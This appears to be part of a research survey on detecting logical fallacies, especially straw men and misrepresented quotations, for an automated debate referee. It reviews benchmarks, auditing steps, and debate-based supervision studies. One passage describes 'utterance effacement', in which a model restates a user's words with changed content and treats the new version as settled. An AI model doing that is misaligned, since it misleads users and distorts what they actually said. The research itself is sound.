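Singh and colleagues also asked the three general-purpose models a simpler yes-or-no question, whether the argument commits a logical fallacy. All three now flagged the matched negatives less often than the ordinary sound class, by 7.7 points for Sonnet 5, 33.2 for Haiku 4.5 and 25.6 for Qwen3.6-27B. They report only these differences, so it is unclear whether the models raised fewer false alarms overall.

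Their explanation is that a list of fallacies forces the model to commit to a type. Most ordinary sound comments fit none of the eight, so "none" is the natural answer. With a yes-or-no question, the model can object to a comment for any reason, and a casual opinion from a news site may seem weaker than a carefully written matched negative.

The gap between ordinary comments and matched negatives therefore depends heavily on the prompt. It also depends on the model, since Qwen3.6-27B had almost no gap even with the full list. Singh and colleagues instead rely on comparing matched negatives with controls, because the same generator wrote both. Changing the generator might alter both false-positive rates, but it should have less effect on which fallacy the detector names. The comparison with controls shows a difference even for Qwen3.6-27B, which gave the original label to matched negatives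 25.5 points more often than to controls.

The yes-or-no answers in this comparison don't name a fallacy, so they can't show whether the model recognised the scheme. The evidence that detectors confuse schemes with errors comes from prompts that ask for a fallacy type. A referee that only has to decide whether a turn breaks one rule might not make the same mistake, and GPT-4's results on the fourteen arguments also suggest this.

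### How far to trust these results

The controls differ from the matched negatives more than the design intends. Gemini's instructions for a control included a check that a reader would identify the intended type of reasoning. The instructions for a matched negative had no such check and put more emphasis on sounding natural. Controls may therefore be more obvious examples of their schemes, which could help explain why ModernBERT flagged 93.5% of them. Some controls may also be real fallacies, since three volunteers judged only 31 of the 40 they checked to be valid.

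The matched negatives did better in a similar check, in which three other volunteers confirmed 67 of 72. ModernBERT still flagged 30 of the 53 confirmed examples based on CoCoLoFa, so faulty examples account for little of the gap. But the volunteers judged only nine examples for each fallacy, and confirmed just seven for appeal to authority and six for hasty generalization.

Appeals to authority are also a problem, because CoCoLoFa's definition of the fallacy covers some arguments that Singh and colleagues count as sound. Yeh and colleagues define it as insisting that a claim is true simply because a valid expert said so, without other evidence. Their example cites Richard Dawkins on evolution. Singh and colleagues consider an argument sound if it cites a genuine expert in the right field, and they told Gemini to add no more credentials than necessary. A detector trained on CoCoLoFa could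 flag such an argument because it has learned the dataset's definition correctly. The crowd workers saw a third definition, which mentioned experts with dubious credentials and reliance on a single opinion.

Singh and colleagues also slightly overstate their case in concluding that ModernBERT has learned which scheme an argument uses but not whether the argument uses it correctly. A BERT model that Yeh and colleagues trained on the same dataset found 89% of the fallacies in its test set. If ModernBERT's recall is similar, it flags fallacies considerably more often than matched negatives (89% versus 58.9%), so it has learned some difference between them. On equal numbers of each, about 40% of its flags would still be false (58.9 / (58.9 + 89)).

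The size of the effect varies by fallacy. ModernBERT's difference in labels ranged from 11 points for appeal to nature to 73 for another type. In a smaller test on Argotario, the model flagged 79% of sound appeals to authority but only 7% of sound generalisations (3 of 44).

The three general-purpose models also had to answer without reasoning first. Longer reasoning might help them check a critical question, or it might lead them to report more faults, as Xu and colleagues found with everyday arguments.

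None of the eight types is a straw man, and the detectors were given each argument on its own. The results support testing a referee on sound arguments that resemble the offence it is meant to detect, but they don't show how often it would wrongly flag a debater for misrepresentation.

### Training on pairs of sound and fallacious arguments

If detectors rely on wording or schemes because their training data allows it, better training data might help. Singh (2026), also the first author of the Scheme Foils paper, tried this in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, a paper for the ACL student research workshop. Singh had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of arguments. The arguments in each pair are supposed to share their topic, structure, tone and most of their wording, but only one is sound. One pair starts with a man who has not eaten for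 12 hours. The sound conclusion is that he is "probably hungry", and the unsound one is that he "must be a terrible guitar player".

Singh added the pairs to CoCoLoFa and fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder. The test had 150 sound and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the sound ones contained phrases such as "experts say" or "therefore" that often appear in fallacies. Singh also gave the test to two Llama models. In some prompts, Singh briefly explained the labels "valid" and "fallacy" and asked the models to choose one for each argument. In others, Singh only asked whether the argument had a logical fallacy.

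| Detector | Fallacies found, of 150 | Sound arguments wrongly flagged, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, CoCoLoFa only | 126 | 96 |
| DeBERTa, with pairs added once | 150 | 54 |
| DeBERTa, with pairs added three times | 143 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "valid" or "fallacy" | 147 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "does this have a fallacy?" | 148 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, "valid" or "fallacy" | 148 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, "does this have a fallacy?" | 150 | 111 |

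Adding the pairs three times reduced DeBERTa's false-positive rate from 64% to 26.7%, and the detector also found more fallacies. One false positive that the retrained version avoided was the argument of someone who decided to go to the gym more often because studies show that exercise is good for the heart. On CoCoLoFa's own test set, however, F1 rose only from 86.2% to 86.6%, so the two versions would have looked almost identical on that score alone.

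Many of the remaining 40 false alarms were on matched negatives. DeBERTa still flagged fair complaints about conflicts of interest as personal attacks, well-supported predictions as slippery slopes, and choices that really have only two options as false dilemmas. In the traffic debate, it might flag the second debater for pointing out that Lund works for the firm that would run the charge. It also missed some fallacies without obvious signal words, such as appeals to pity and the assumption that one event caused another because it came first.

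Singh argues that a fine-tuned model is safer than a prompted one because users may word their questions badly. This matters less for a referee, whose builder writes the prompt once and can test it. With the better prompt, Llama 3.1 8B found more fallacies than the retrained DeBERTa and raised about a third as many false alarms. It flagged 81 sound arguments when the prompt mentioned only fallacies. Singh and colleagues used very similar wording for their yes-or-no question, which may partly explain why their models flagged so many ordinary comments.

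The experiment leaves some doubt about what DeBERTa learned. Guitar playing has nothing to do with food, so a model could spot the bad argument from its change of subject without assessing the inference. Singh trained each version only once and also collected the test arguments, although two other annotators checked 60 of them and agreed on 88%. Singh lists the straw man and personal attack among CoCoLoFa's eight types, but that dataset contains neither, so it is unclear how many of the 703 pairs involve a straw man. Neither paper reports testing the retrained model on Scheme Foils, which would show whether the improvement extends to arguments with the same scheme but new wording.

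### Auditing a test set

Singh and colleagues propose an audit that a builder can apply to any test set. The version below follows their main steps, with additions for a debate referee.

1. **List what each flag means.** For every offence the referee can flag, write down the scheme it uses and the critical question it fails. For a straw man, the pattern is to restate an opponent's position and then attack it, and the question is whether the opponent's words commit him to that position. Settle borderline cases in advance, such as whether citing one genuine expert is enough.

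2. **Count the matched negatives already in the sound class.** Have two people sort a random sample without seeing the referee's output. Include some known fallacies to check that the readers are paying attention, and report counts as well as percentages. The sample should be fairly large. If 2% of the class are matched negatives, a sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none, while a sample of 150 has about a 5% chance.

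3. **Write the missing arguments.** For each fallacious turn, write a matched negative and a control on the same topic. If a language model writes them, give it equally strict instructions for both and use a model from a different family to check the results. For a straw man, the builder can keep the reply and change the earlier turn. "My opponent wants to ban cars" misrepresents someone who proposed a morning fee, but it is accurate if he proposed a ban. A detector that ignores the earlier turn has to give both versions the same answer.

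4. **Have people check the new arguments.** They should see everything the referee will see, and they should not know which answer the builder expects. Remove any argument that most of them consider fallacious. Check several examples of each offence, because an overall rate of 93% can hide a type where a third of the examples are faulty.

5. **Run the referee exactly as it will run in debates.** Use the final prompt, the same amount of reasoning and the same amount of earlier debate. Then try another wording to see how much the results change. Report the false-positive rate separately for ordinary sound turns and matched negatives, along with recall. With 100 matched negatives, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If the referee names the offence, also compare the labels it gives to matched negatives and controls.

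6. **Count the pairs it tells apart.** A referee gets credit for a pair only if it flags the fallacy and passes its matched negative. One that flags everything scores zero, as does one that flags nothing. One that flags turns at random with probability *p* gets *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right, which is never more than 25%.

The builder should keep some pairs out of training and prompt design. Otherwise the referee may learn the habits of whoever wrote the pairs, and a good score on them would be weak evidence that it judges real debaters well.

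## Detecting a straw man by comparing two texts

A reader can detect most fallacies from the passage alone. For example, someone can see that two bad Hondas don't prove a whole brand unreliable without looking anything up. A straw man is harder to detect because the reader has to compare the opponent's words with the attacker's version of them, and the attacker usually supplies only their own version.

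In Helwe and colleagues' formal definition of a straw man, one person claims P, and another restates it as a distorted claim P′, attacks P′ and concludes that P is false. In their example, the speaker reports that someone wants better internet security, then dismisses "his panic about hackers". The reader can compare the report with the dismissal, but has to trust that the speaker reported the man's claim accurately. The reply "My opponent wants to ban cars" doesn't report the original claim, so a detector that reads only this reply has no P to compare with P′.

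A more precise definition of a straw man doesn't solve this, because no definition contains what the opponent said. In 2024, Pan and colleagues gave seven models either the ordinary definitions of MAFALDA's fallacies or the formal ones. With the formal definitions, GPT-4's macro F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.50, while GPT-3.5's fell from 0.31 to 0.27. Those scores are averages over every fallacy in the set, so the effect on straw men may have been different.

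Labelling text one sentence at a time has the same limit. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) describes 38 types of bias that can appear in a single sentence, including the straw man. A reader can suspect a straw man from a sentence like "Critics want to abolish the police", but has to check what the critics said to confirm it.

### Distorting, selecting and inventing

Philosophers now recognise three forms of straw man. Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguished the first two in 2006, and Aikin and John Casey later added the third. *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) illustrates all three.

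The textbook straw man distorts a position. In one example, Philo says that many people want the American Philosophical Association to change its job interviews, which are expensive and stressful. Sophia replies that completely abandoning the system would be undesirable, though nobody had suggested doing so.

In the second form, the weak man, the attacker refutes only the opponent's weakest argument but treats the whole case as lost. Serenity argues for eating local food because it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, doesn't travel across the country, and supports local farms. Archer answers that the fuel saved on transport is tiny, and calls the whole movement ludicrous. He describes the transport argument accurately and may be right about the fuel, but he doesn't address the other reasons.

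The third form is the hollow man, where the attacker invents a silly view and attributes it to a vaguely described group. In a 2012 newspaper column, Peggy Noonan wrote an imaginary speech for "some left-wing men", in which they claim that supporting abortion rights entitles them to insult women. She named no one who held this view.

Each form requires a detector to read something different.

| Form | What the attacker does | What the detector has to read |
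|---|---|---|
| Distorted position | Attacks a changed version of the opponent's claim | Everything the opponent said about that claim |
| Weak man | Refutes one poor argument and dismisses the whole case | All the opponent's arguments for the claim |
| Hollow man | Attacks an invented view | The whole transcript if the view is attributed to the opponent; outside sources if it is attributed to "some people" |

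A hollow man is hardest to prove when the invented view is attributed to people outside the debate. A failed search doesn't show that nobody holds the view, though finding one person who does is enough to show that the debater didn't invent it. A referee could ask the debater for a name or a source instead of accusing them of inventing the view.

Aikin and Casey also argue that each form can be harmless. A music teacher who tells a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to make a point about intonation. Someone can attack a very bad argument from a blog without suggesting that the other side has no better ones. Logic textbooks contain many invented arguments that few sensible people would make. In their view, a straw man becomes a fallacy when the attacker uses it to end the discussion too early and make the opponent look unworthy of a serious answer.

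A referee would struggle to apply that test, because deciding whether a discussion ended too early means judging how much attention the remaining arguments deserved. Under the Standpoint Rule, the referee checks only whether the opponent put the standpoint forward. But the rule doesn't clearly cover the weak man, since Serenity did put forward both the view Archer attacks and the argument he refutes. Anyone building a detector for weak man arguments would need a separate rule and label, because the evidence is different.

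### What a speaker is committed to

Walton explains the straw man in terms of commitments, the claims a speaker has accepted in a discussion and can be asked to defend. Someone creates a straw man by attributing the wrong commitments to an opponent and then attacking those. Commitments are different from beliefs, so if the first debater privately wants to ban cars but has only proposed a fee, he only has to defend the fee. Walton's definition suits a referee, which has only the transcript to judge from.

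Commitments can change during a debate. If the first debater withdraws a proposed ban and proposes a fee instead, an attack on the ban is out of date, even though the word "ban" appears in the transcript. A debater's commitments also extend slightly beyond his exact words. Someone who proposes a £5 charge is committed to having some way of collecting it, even if he doesn't mention one. It is less clear whether he is committed to every effect of the charge.

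Da San Martino and colleagues also follow Walton in defining a straw man as the replacement of an opponent's proposition with a similar one. The similarity makes a straw man persuasive, but it also means that a program can't detect one only by measuring how alike two texts are. Such a program may give "charge cars to enter the centre" and "ban cars from the centre" a high similarity score because they share a subject and many of their words.

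### The comparison, step by step

Suppose the first debater says, "We should charge drivers £5 to enter the centre between seven and ten on weekday mornings. Disabled drivers and delivery vans would be exempt." The second replies, "My opponent wants to ban cars. Shops would get no deliveries, and disabled people who depend on a car would be stuck at home." A detector can compare the two turns in five steps.

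**1. Find the attribution.** The words "My opponent wants" introduce the position to check, and the next sentence is a prediction of its consequences. Some attributions have no such phrase. If the second debater had only said "A ban on cars would ruin the shops", she would still have implied that her opponent proposed one. The detector should therefore identify the position each attack targets, as well as search for words like "wants" and "claims".

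**2. Retrieve what the opponent said.** The detector needs every passage about the charge, including the exemptions and anything he later withdrew. Searching for shared words can miss the right passage. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen, 2024) gives an example from a news interview. A guest says this will be his 20th time as a television commentator from Rome, and the host answers, "you've been doing this for a while now", which restates the point with hardly any of the same words.

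The detector also has to go back to the opponent's original turn, because later summaries may already contain the distortion. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes utterance effacement, in which a model restates a user's words with different content and treats the new version as already agreed. The user then has to notice the change and reopen something that looks settled. The same could happen in a debate. If the second debater later says "We have established that this plan is a ban" and nobody objects, a detector that retrieves this sentence as the first debater's position will compare the distortion with itself and find no discrepancy.

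**3. Restate both positions as claims.** The first debater claims that drivers who are not exempt should pay £5 to enter the centre between seven and ten on weekdays, and that disabled drivers and delivery vans should enter free. The claim attributed to him is that cars should not be allowed in the centre.

Errors in a summary can create a straw man or hide one. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies errors in summaries of conversations, which makes it a useful checklist. A summary may exaggerate, confuse the speakers, misread an idiom or turn a question into a statement. If the first debater had asked "Would a ban really be so terrible?", a careless summary could present him as supporting a ban.

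Improving a claim is also a mistake, which Aikin and Casey call an iron man. In their example, the journalist Lesley Stahl asked the politician Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with Ronald Reagan's record of raising taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan had ever raised them. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall by the end of Reagan's presidency, which is a much easier claim to defend. Anyone who took this to be Cantor's position would think Stahl had missed his point, although she had answered what he said. A referee that improves one debater's claim risks being unfair to the other, as Lewiński described.

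**4. Test entailment.** One text entails another when anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. The detector checks whether the first debater's claims entail the position attributed to him. They don't, because someone can support the charge and still want cars in the centre. The claims even conflict with a ban, since nobody can pay to drive into a place that is closed to cars.

Models trained for this task usually label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction, or neutral, which means neither. A contradiction is strong evidence of a distortion, but a neutral result is weaker evidence because it covers both fair and unfair inferences.

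**5. Ask whether the difference matters to the attack.** The referee can check this by putting the opponent's real position into the reply and rereading it: "My opponent wants to charge most drivers £5 on weekday mornings. Shops would get no deliveries." The second sentence no longer follows, because delivery vans are exempt. The objection about disabled people fails for the same reason. The whole attack depends on the distortion, so the referee should flag it.

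If she had said "My opponent wants to charge drivers, and that would need cameras on every road into the centre", her version would have left out the hours and exemptions. But the objection applies equally to the full plan, so the referee shouldn't flag it.

The flag should include both passages and an explanation of how they differ. A referee could also ask the first debater whether he accepts the restatement, although the debater has a reason to reject even a fair one.

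### Testing entailment in both directions

The fourth step checks whether the original entails the restatement. Checking whether the restatement entails the original is also useful. The table compares four restatements with one claim, that drivers should pay to enter the centre on weekday mornings.

| Restatement | Does the original entail it? | Does it entail the original? | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
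| Anyone driving into the centre on a weekday morning should pay | Yes | Yes | Paraphrase |
| Drivers should sometimes pay to enter the centre | Yes | No | Weaker |
| Drivers should pay to enter the centre at all times | No | Yes | Stronger |
| Nobody should drive into the centre | No | No | Different policy |

Two texts are strict paraphrases when each entails the other. A debater's summary of an opponent's argument doesn't need to meet that standard. If the summary only omits detail, the original will usually entail it, but it won't entail the original. A detector that required a strict paraphrase would therefore flag nearly every short summary.

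Testing only the first direction, whether the original claim entails the restatement, misses straw men that weaken a position. Suppose the first debater says that the charge would cut bus delays by a quarter. The second replies: "He says it would reduce delays to some extent. That isn't worth £5 a day." His claim entails her version, because a cut of a quarter is a reduction to some extent. Her version doesn't entail his claim, so the second direction shows that she left information out. Putting "a quarter" back into her reply shows that the omission matters, because her objection depends on making the benefit sound small.

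Dropping a qualification can also make a claim ambiguous. "He wants to charge drivers" could mean that he would charge some drivers at some times, which his proposal entails, or every driver at all times, which it doesn't. A cautious referee would choose the reading that makes the critic's report accurate, unless the rest of her attack rules out that reading.

Many restatements in ordinary conversation also fail a strict test but are still fair. In another interview in the data from Wegmann and colleagues, a guest says that his wife is "going through the same thing herself", and the host replies that she is also looking for work. The guest's words alone don't entail this, but the earlier conversation makes it clear. Wegmann and colleagues therefore define context-dependent paraphrases as passages that mean approximately the same thing in a given situation, even if they would not in others.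 The entailment test also needs context, so the detector should run it with the transcript available.

### A fair inference to an unwelcome consequence

The second debater could make a better argument against the charge: "Five pounds a day is about £1,250 a year. A cleaner on a low wage who starts work at eight can't pay that, so this plan is a ban for the low-paid."

The first debater never mentioned the low-paid, and his proposal (P) does not entail a ban on anyone. But the second debater added claims about working days and wages (B), and if they are true, her conclusion (C) has some force. P alone does not entail C, but P and B together may. A detector that tests only P against C will return "neutral", and if it also treats every neutral result as a distortion, it will flag a legitimate objection. The word "ban" makes this false alarm even more likely.

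A debater's wording usually shows whether she is predicting an effect of her opponent's plan or attributing a position to him. "This plan is a ban for the low-paid" describes an effect. He can answer that cleaners could take the bus or that the council could exempt them, and the judge can decide who is right. "My opponent wants to keep low-paid people out of the centre" attributes a goal to him, which the facts about wages can't establish. People often want something without wanting its effects, as a patient may want an operation but not the scar. The referee should flag the second version unless the opponent has said that he wants this result. If she asks whether he accepts the effect and he says yes, she can attack him for accepting it.

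Some wordings are ambiguous. For example, "My opponent would keep low-paid people out" could describe either an aim or a result, so a cautious referee would not flag it as a straw man.

Wegmann and colleagues faced similar cases in interviews. In one, a guest says that people outside the country have no constitutional protections, and the host asks whether he therefore has no problem with Facebook giving the government access to the private accounts of people who apply to enter. The researchers do not count this as a paraphrase, because the host adds a conclusion that goes beyond what the guest said. That is the right label for their purpose, but it doesn't make the question unfair, since the guest can say no. A model trained on these labels learns to separate paraphrases from everything else, but it would need another step to separate a fair challenge from a false attribution.

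### A true but unrepresentative quotation

Suppose the first debater had said: "I would love a centre without cars one day. But a ban would hurt people who have no other way to travel, so I propose a morning charge." The second replies: "My opponent told us he 'would love a centre without cars'. How would the shops get their deliveries?"

The quotation is exact, so a check for verbatim accuracy would pass it. A detector that retrieves only the quoted sentence would pass it too, because he did say that he would love a centre without cars. But the reply leaves the judge to assume that he is proposing one. To find the problem, the detector has to extract this implied claim in the first step and compare it with his whole turn, where he rejects a ban and gives his reason.

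The same quotation can be fair in another argument. If she had said "He would love a centre without cars one day, so don't expect the charge to stay at £5", she would have used his wish as evidence for a prediction. He might reply that the wish has nothing to do with the price, but she would not have misdescribed his plan.

A reply can also mislead by selection, without quoting anything. Suppose he gives three reasons for the charge: faster buses, cleaner air and money for the council. She replies: "He says the charge would raise money. The cameras would cost more than it brings in, so his plan fails." She reports the argument about money accurately and may have refuted it, but she ignores his other two reasons, which makes this a weak man. To find the fault, the detector has to list all his reasons and check whether her conclusion follows with two of them unanswered. If she had ended with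 "so the argument about money fails", the reply would have been fair. This check is difficult in long debates, where an opponent may give a dozen reasons and the detector has to decide which ones matter.

### How well people recognise a distortion

Readers disagree even about whether a reply restates what someone said. Wegmann and colleagues collected 5,581 judgments on 600 exchanges between hosts and guests on the American networks NPR and CNN, from annotators with 15 minutes of training each. Agreement, measured with a coefficient that works like kappa but allows for many annotators, was 0.32 on a set with roughly equal numbers of paraphrases and other replies, and 0.23 on a random set.

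In the random set, annotators often saw a paraphrase where most others didn't. By majority vote, only 13 of the 100 exchanges contained one. Annotators matched the majority 72% of the time on average, but would have matched it 87% of the time by always answering "no". Some exchanges have no clear answer. When a guest said that maybe the money would help and the host replied that it couldn't hurt, 9 of 20 annotators called the reply a paraphrase. Anyone building a debate referee should expect similar disagreement about whether a debater has restated a position at all, even before considering whether the restatement is fair.

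Models did moderately well on this task in 2024. Wegmann and colleagues report F1 scores from 0.73 to 0.81 for systems that included GPT-4, Llama 2 and a fine-tuned DeBERTa. Paraphrases make up 54% of the full dataset. If their share of the test set is similar, labeling every exchange a paraphrase would give an F1 score of about 0.70. Newer models may do much better.

Readers disagree at least as much about straw men when no opponent's text exists. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology. They suspected that the phrase annoys readers when the rejected alternative is a position nobody holds, as in "this is counted rather than assumed". Four researchers in the field read the same 151 passages and marked those where the rejected alternative was a straw man, defined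 as something no competent author would seriously adopt or defend.

The four coders marked 42, 7, 40 and 12 straw men. Kappa between pairs of coders ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. The two who marked about 40 passages each had a kappa of 0.16, which implies that they agreed on only about 16 passages, compared with about 11 expected by chance. GPT-6 models agreed with the coders no better than the coders agreed with each other. When the models were given only the definition, their kappa with one of the coders was 0.14 to 0.17. When the prompt also included passages that people had coded, kappa was 0.27 with that coder and 0.22 with another.

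This task differed from checking a debate because the passages had no opponent to misquote. The coders had to judge what a competent researcher might believe, which is closer to looking for a hollow man. The results therefore don't show how well the same people or models would agree if they could compare two texts. They suggest that a builder shouldn't ask annotators whether a position sounds like a caricature, because people have very different ideas of what anyone would seriously defend.

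A debater can also misdescribe the other side without meaning to. Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, asked supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the US health care law, to write the most common arguments on both sides. The task was a game that gave participants an incentive to imitate the other side well, but they had limited success. They also had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitations. People who knew more about politics described their own side better, but not the other side.

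In general, the imitations were less extreme than the real arguments, whereas most examples of straw men turn a modest proposal into an outrageous one. If debaters often misstate the other side's argument by making it milder or simply different, a detector trained to look for exaggeration will miss many of the errors. Yeomans's participants were describing a whole political camp, though, while a debater responds to an opponent's specific words. The participants were also not trying to win an argument, and someone who is may well exaggerate more.

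### Published accuracy on straw men

Few benchmarks report a separate score for the straw man. The table collects the available results and adds what each model could read.

| Dataset and year of results | Model | F1 on the class | Could the model read the original position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC, "fallacy of extension", 2024 | Llama-2, fine-tuned | 0.60 | Sometimes; some examples are short dialogues |
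| LOGIC, "fallacy of extension", 2024 | Llama-2, fine-tuned with the logical structure tree | 0.72 | Sometimes |
| FAINA, whole posts, 2026 | AlBERTo (TiGRO) | 0 | Only if the post repeats it |
| FAINA, whole posts, 2026 | OpenAI model, GPT-5 series (UNICA) | 0 | Only if the post repeats it |
| FAINA, whole posts, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B (RBG-AI) | 0.18 | Only if the post repeats it |
| FAINA, marked passages, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B (RBG-AI) | 0.07 | Only if the post repeats it |

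Scores are higher on the dataset that sometimes gives a model both sides, as expected if the original position helps. But the gap could also arise because the datasets differ in language, style and how many straw men they contain, or because the LOGIC scores measure only classification.

Other benchmarks that mention straw men don't settle this. Da San Martino and colleagues merged the straw man class with two others, so it has no score of its own. When Pan and colleagues tested models on news propaganda, they added up to four sentences from the article on either side of each passage. This context helps a model follow the journalist's argument, but it reveals a misquoted politician's position only if the journalist reported it correctly nearby. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) includes the straw man among ten fallacies, but it tests whether fallacious arguments sway a model. A model could resist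 a straw man because it already rejects the conclusion, without detecting that the argument misrepresents someone's position.

None of the tests behind the scores in the table always supplied the opponent's own words as a separate text, and the scores do not show how often a detector would wrongly flag a fair restatement. A builder can fill both gaps by collecting debate replies that people have compared with the opponent's turn and labelled as straw men or fair. The fair replies should include brief summaries, unwelcome predictions and accurate quotations, because a simple entailment test gets these wrong. Running the detector with and without the opponent's turn would then show whether it uses that text.

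## Checking quotations and cited evidence

Debaters can also misrepresent reports, statistics and scientific studies. Checking for this still means comparing two texts, but the referee now has to obtain the original from outside the debate, and it may be hundreds of pages long. Direct quotations are easier to check, because a program can search the source for the quoted words.

### Exact matching

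The program takes the words between the quotation marks, ignores differences in capitals and spacing, and looks for the same sequence in the source. It gives the same result every time, however persuasive the debater is.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) checked quotations in debates between people. Two debaters argued for different answers to a question about a science fiction story that the judge had not read, and only one of the answers was right. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge's screen highlighted verbatim quotations in yellow and listed them in the order they appear in the story. Judges had seen only 3.5% of the story on average by the end of a debate, but they chose the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates.

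In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran similar debates between language models. A tool marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and judges were instructed to trust only the verified ones. With GPT-4 Turbo debating, human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The models are long out of date, and the scores reflect the whole set-up, not just the quotation check. But Khan and colleagues consider verified evidence essential to their results, because without it a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

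Genuine quotations can still mislead. Michael and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. The experts quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, and the judge's screen highlighted their quotations in the same way. Even so, judges were right only 74% of the time, and experts arguing for a wrong answer deceived them in 40% of cases. In about half of the wrong verdicts, the judge had failed to get a dishonest expert to reveal the key passage.

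In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage, which probably explains much of the difference. But opponents don't always find it. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence.

Exact matching also checks only what debaters quote, so a debater who paraphrases everything leaves the program nothing to check. When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 debate in 2023, it used 127 characters of new quotation per round out of the 500 allowed, compared with 362 for human debaters.

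A quotation can match its source and still misrepresent it. If the matching rule lets debaters shorten a quotation with an ellipsis, one of them can turn "the charge would not reduce delays" into "the charge would … reduce delays", and both fragments will match. A match also means little when the quotation is a single word such as "ban", which appears in many reports on traffic. A failed match may result from a typing error or a different edition rather than dishonesty, so "unverified" is a safer label than "fabricated".

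### Quotation out of context

Suppose Dr Lund's report to the council says, "A morning charge would cut bus delays by a quarter if the council also built bus lanes. Without the lanes, we found almost no change." The first debater argues, "Dr Lund writes that 'a morning charge would cut bus delays by a quarter'. So we don't need expensive bus lanes."

Every quoted word is in the report, in the right order, so the quotation passes an exact-match check. The referee can find the problem as with a selective quotation from an opponent, by reading the surrounding sentences, working out what the debater is using the quotation to show, and putting the missing condition back into his argument. Here the next sentence contradicts him, and the case against bus lanes fails. The shortened quotation would have been harmless if he had been proposing the charge and the lanes together.

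Only the first of these steps is mechanical, and even that can fail. The condition might be forty pages away, in a chapter on the report's assumptions. The quoted words might also be someone else's. For example, Lund could quote a shopkeeper's fear that "the charge would ruin us" and then show that sales rose. A debater could then present the fear as Lund's finding.

The benchmark from Xu and colleagues can't test this comparison because its posts don't include the quoted source. A dataset about medical research comes closer to allowing such a test.

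### From a real study to a false claim

Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, collected 184 false health claims that cite a genuine scientific publication. They found the claims through Health Feedback, an organisation that works with scientists to check such claims. One claim was that the spike proteins produced after RNA vaccination can damage blood vessels. The study cited for it concluded that vaccination could protect against this damage.

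Most cases are less blatant, and the false claim starts from something true. For each false claim, such as that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, annotators wrote out the steps someone would need to get from the study to the claim.

- **Accurate premise:** the study found that chloroquine reduced infection by a coronavirus.
- **Context from the study:** the researchers used cell cultures, and the virus was the one that causes SARS, not COVID-19.
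- **False premises:** what works in cells will work in people, and the two viruses will respond in the same way.

The accurate premise supports the claim only when combined with the false premises. The second debater's argument that a £5 charge would be a ban for the low-paid has the same structure, because she adds premises about wages to her opponent's proposal, but hers may well be true. A referee therefore can't object just because a conclusion goes beyond the source. It has to identify the added premise and decide whether it is true.

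Glockner and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, both released in 2023. The models received the claim, the accurate premise and the context, and had to write the false premise and choose its fallacy from a list of nine. In an easier test, they also received the false premise and only had to name the fallacy. The table gives results for the best prompts.

| | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Random choice |
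|---|---|---|---|
| False steps with the right fallacy named | 32% | 22% | 13% |
| Arguments with at least one step named correctly | 57% | 42% | 26% |
| Right fallacy named when the false premise is given | 77% | 65% | not reported |

The 57% is less impressive than it looks because random choice succeeds in about a quarter of the arguments. Each argument contains 2.4 false steps on average, so a model has several chances to get one right.

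GPT-4 was better at explaining the false step than at naming it. People who checked a sample judged that 87% of the premises GPT-4 wrote with the better of two prompts would fill the gap between the study and the claim. Only about half both filled the gap and had the right fallacy label. The explanation is more useful to a referee, because a debater can answer "you are assuming that people respond like cells in a dish" more easily than an accusation of "fallacy of composition".

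*MisSynth* (2025) reports a large gain from training on synthetic examples, but the gain applies only to the easier test, where the prompt already contains the false premise. In a debate, the referee would have to find that premise first.

MISSCI has two other limits. Its context notes paraphrase fact-checking articles, whose writers had already identified what was wrong. It also contains no accurate claims, so researchers can't use it to measure how often a model would accuse someone who had reported a study correctly.

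### Checking a claim against the study itself

In a follow-up, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) replaced the notes with passages from the original papers. The new dataset, MISSCIPlus, has 114 arguments, 84 of them for testing. With the same information about each fallacy in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo identified at least one false step in 62% of the arguments when given the notes and 45% when given the original passages, even though the researchers had already selected the relevant passages. When the task was to find those passages, the best search method ranked one that undermines the claim first in 65% of cases, with the researchers specifying which passage the claim started from.

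Glockner and colleagues also tested models that decide whether scientific evidence supports a claim, which is what a referee would use a citation checker to do. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on three existing datasets, separately and together. The resulting models were 82% to 91% accurate on test data from the same sources, but they classified 37% to 56% of the false claims in MISSCIPlus as supported.

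The drop shows that scores on ordinary fact-checking can be a poor guide to performance on adversarial argument. The cited passages are often about the same subject as the claim or a closely related one, such as chloroquine instead of hydroxychloroquine, so they can seem to support a claim they don't justify. When a passage contained both the basis for the claim and the detail that undermined it, the models' answers hardly changed. Careless summaries contain many kinds of error, but a debater trying to win will look for passages that seem to support a false claim. A checker's score on ordinary summaries therefore probably overstates how well it would do in a debate.

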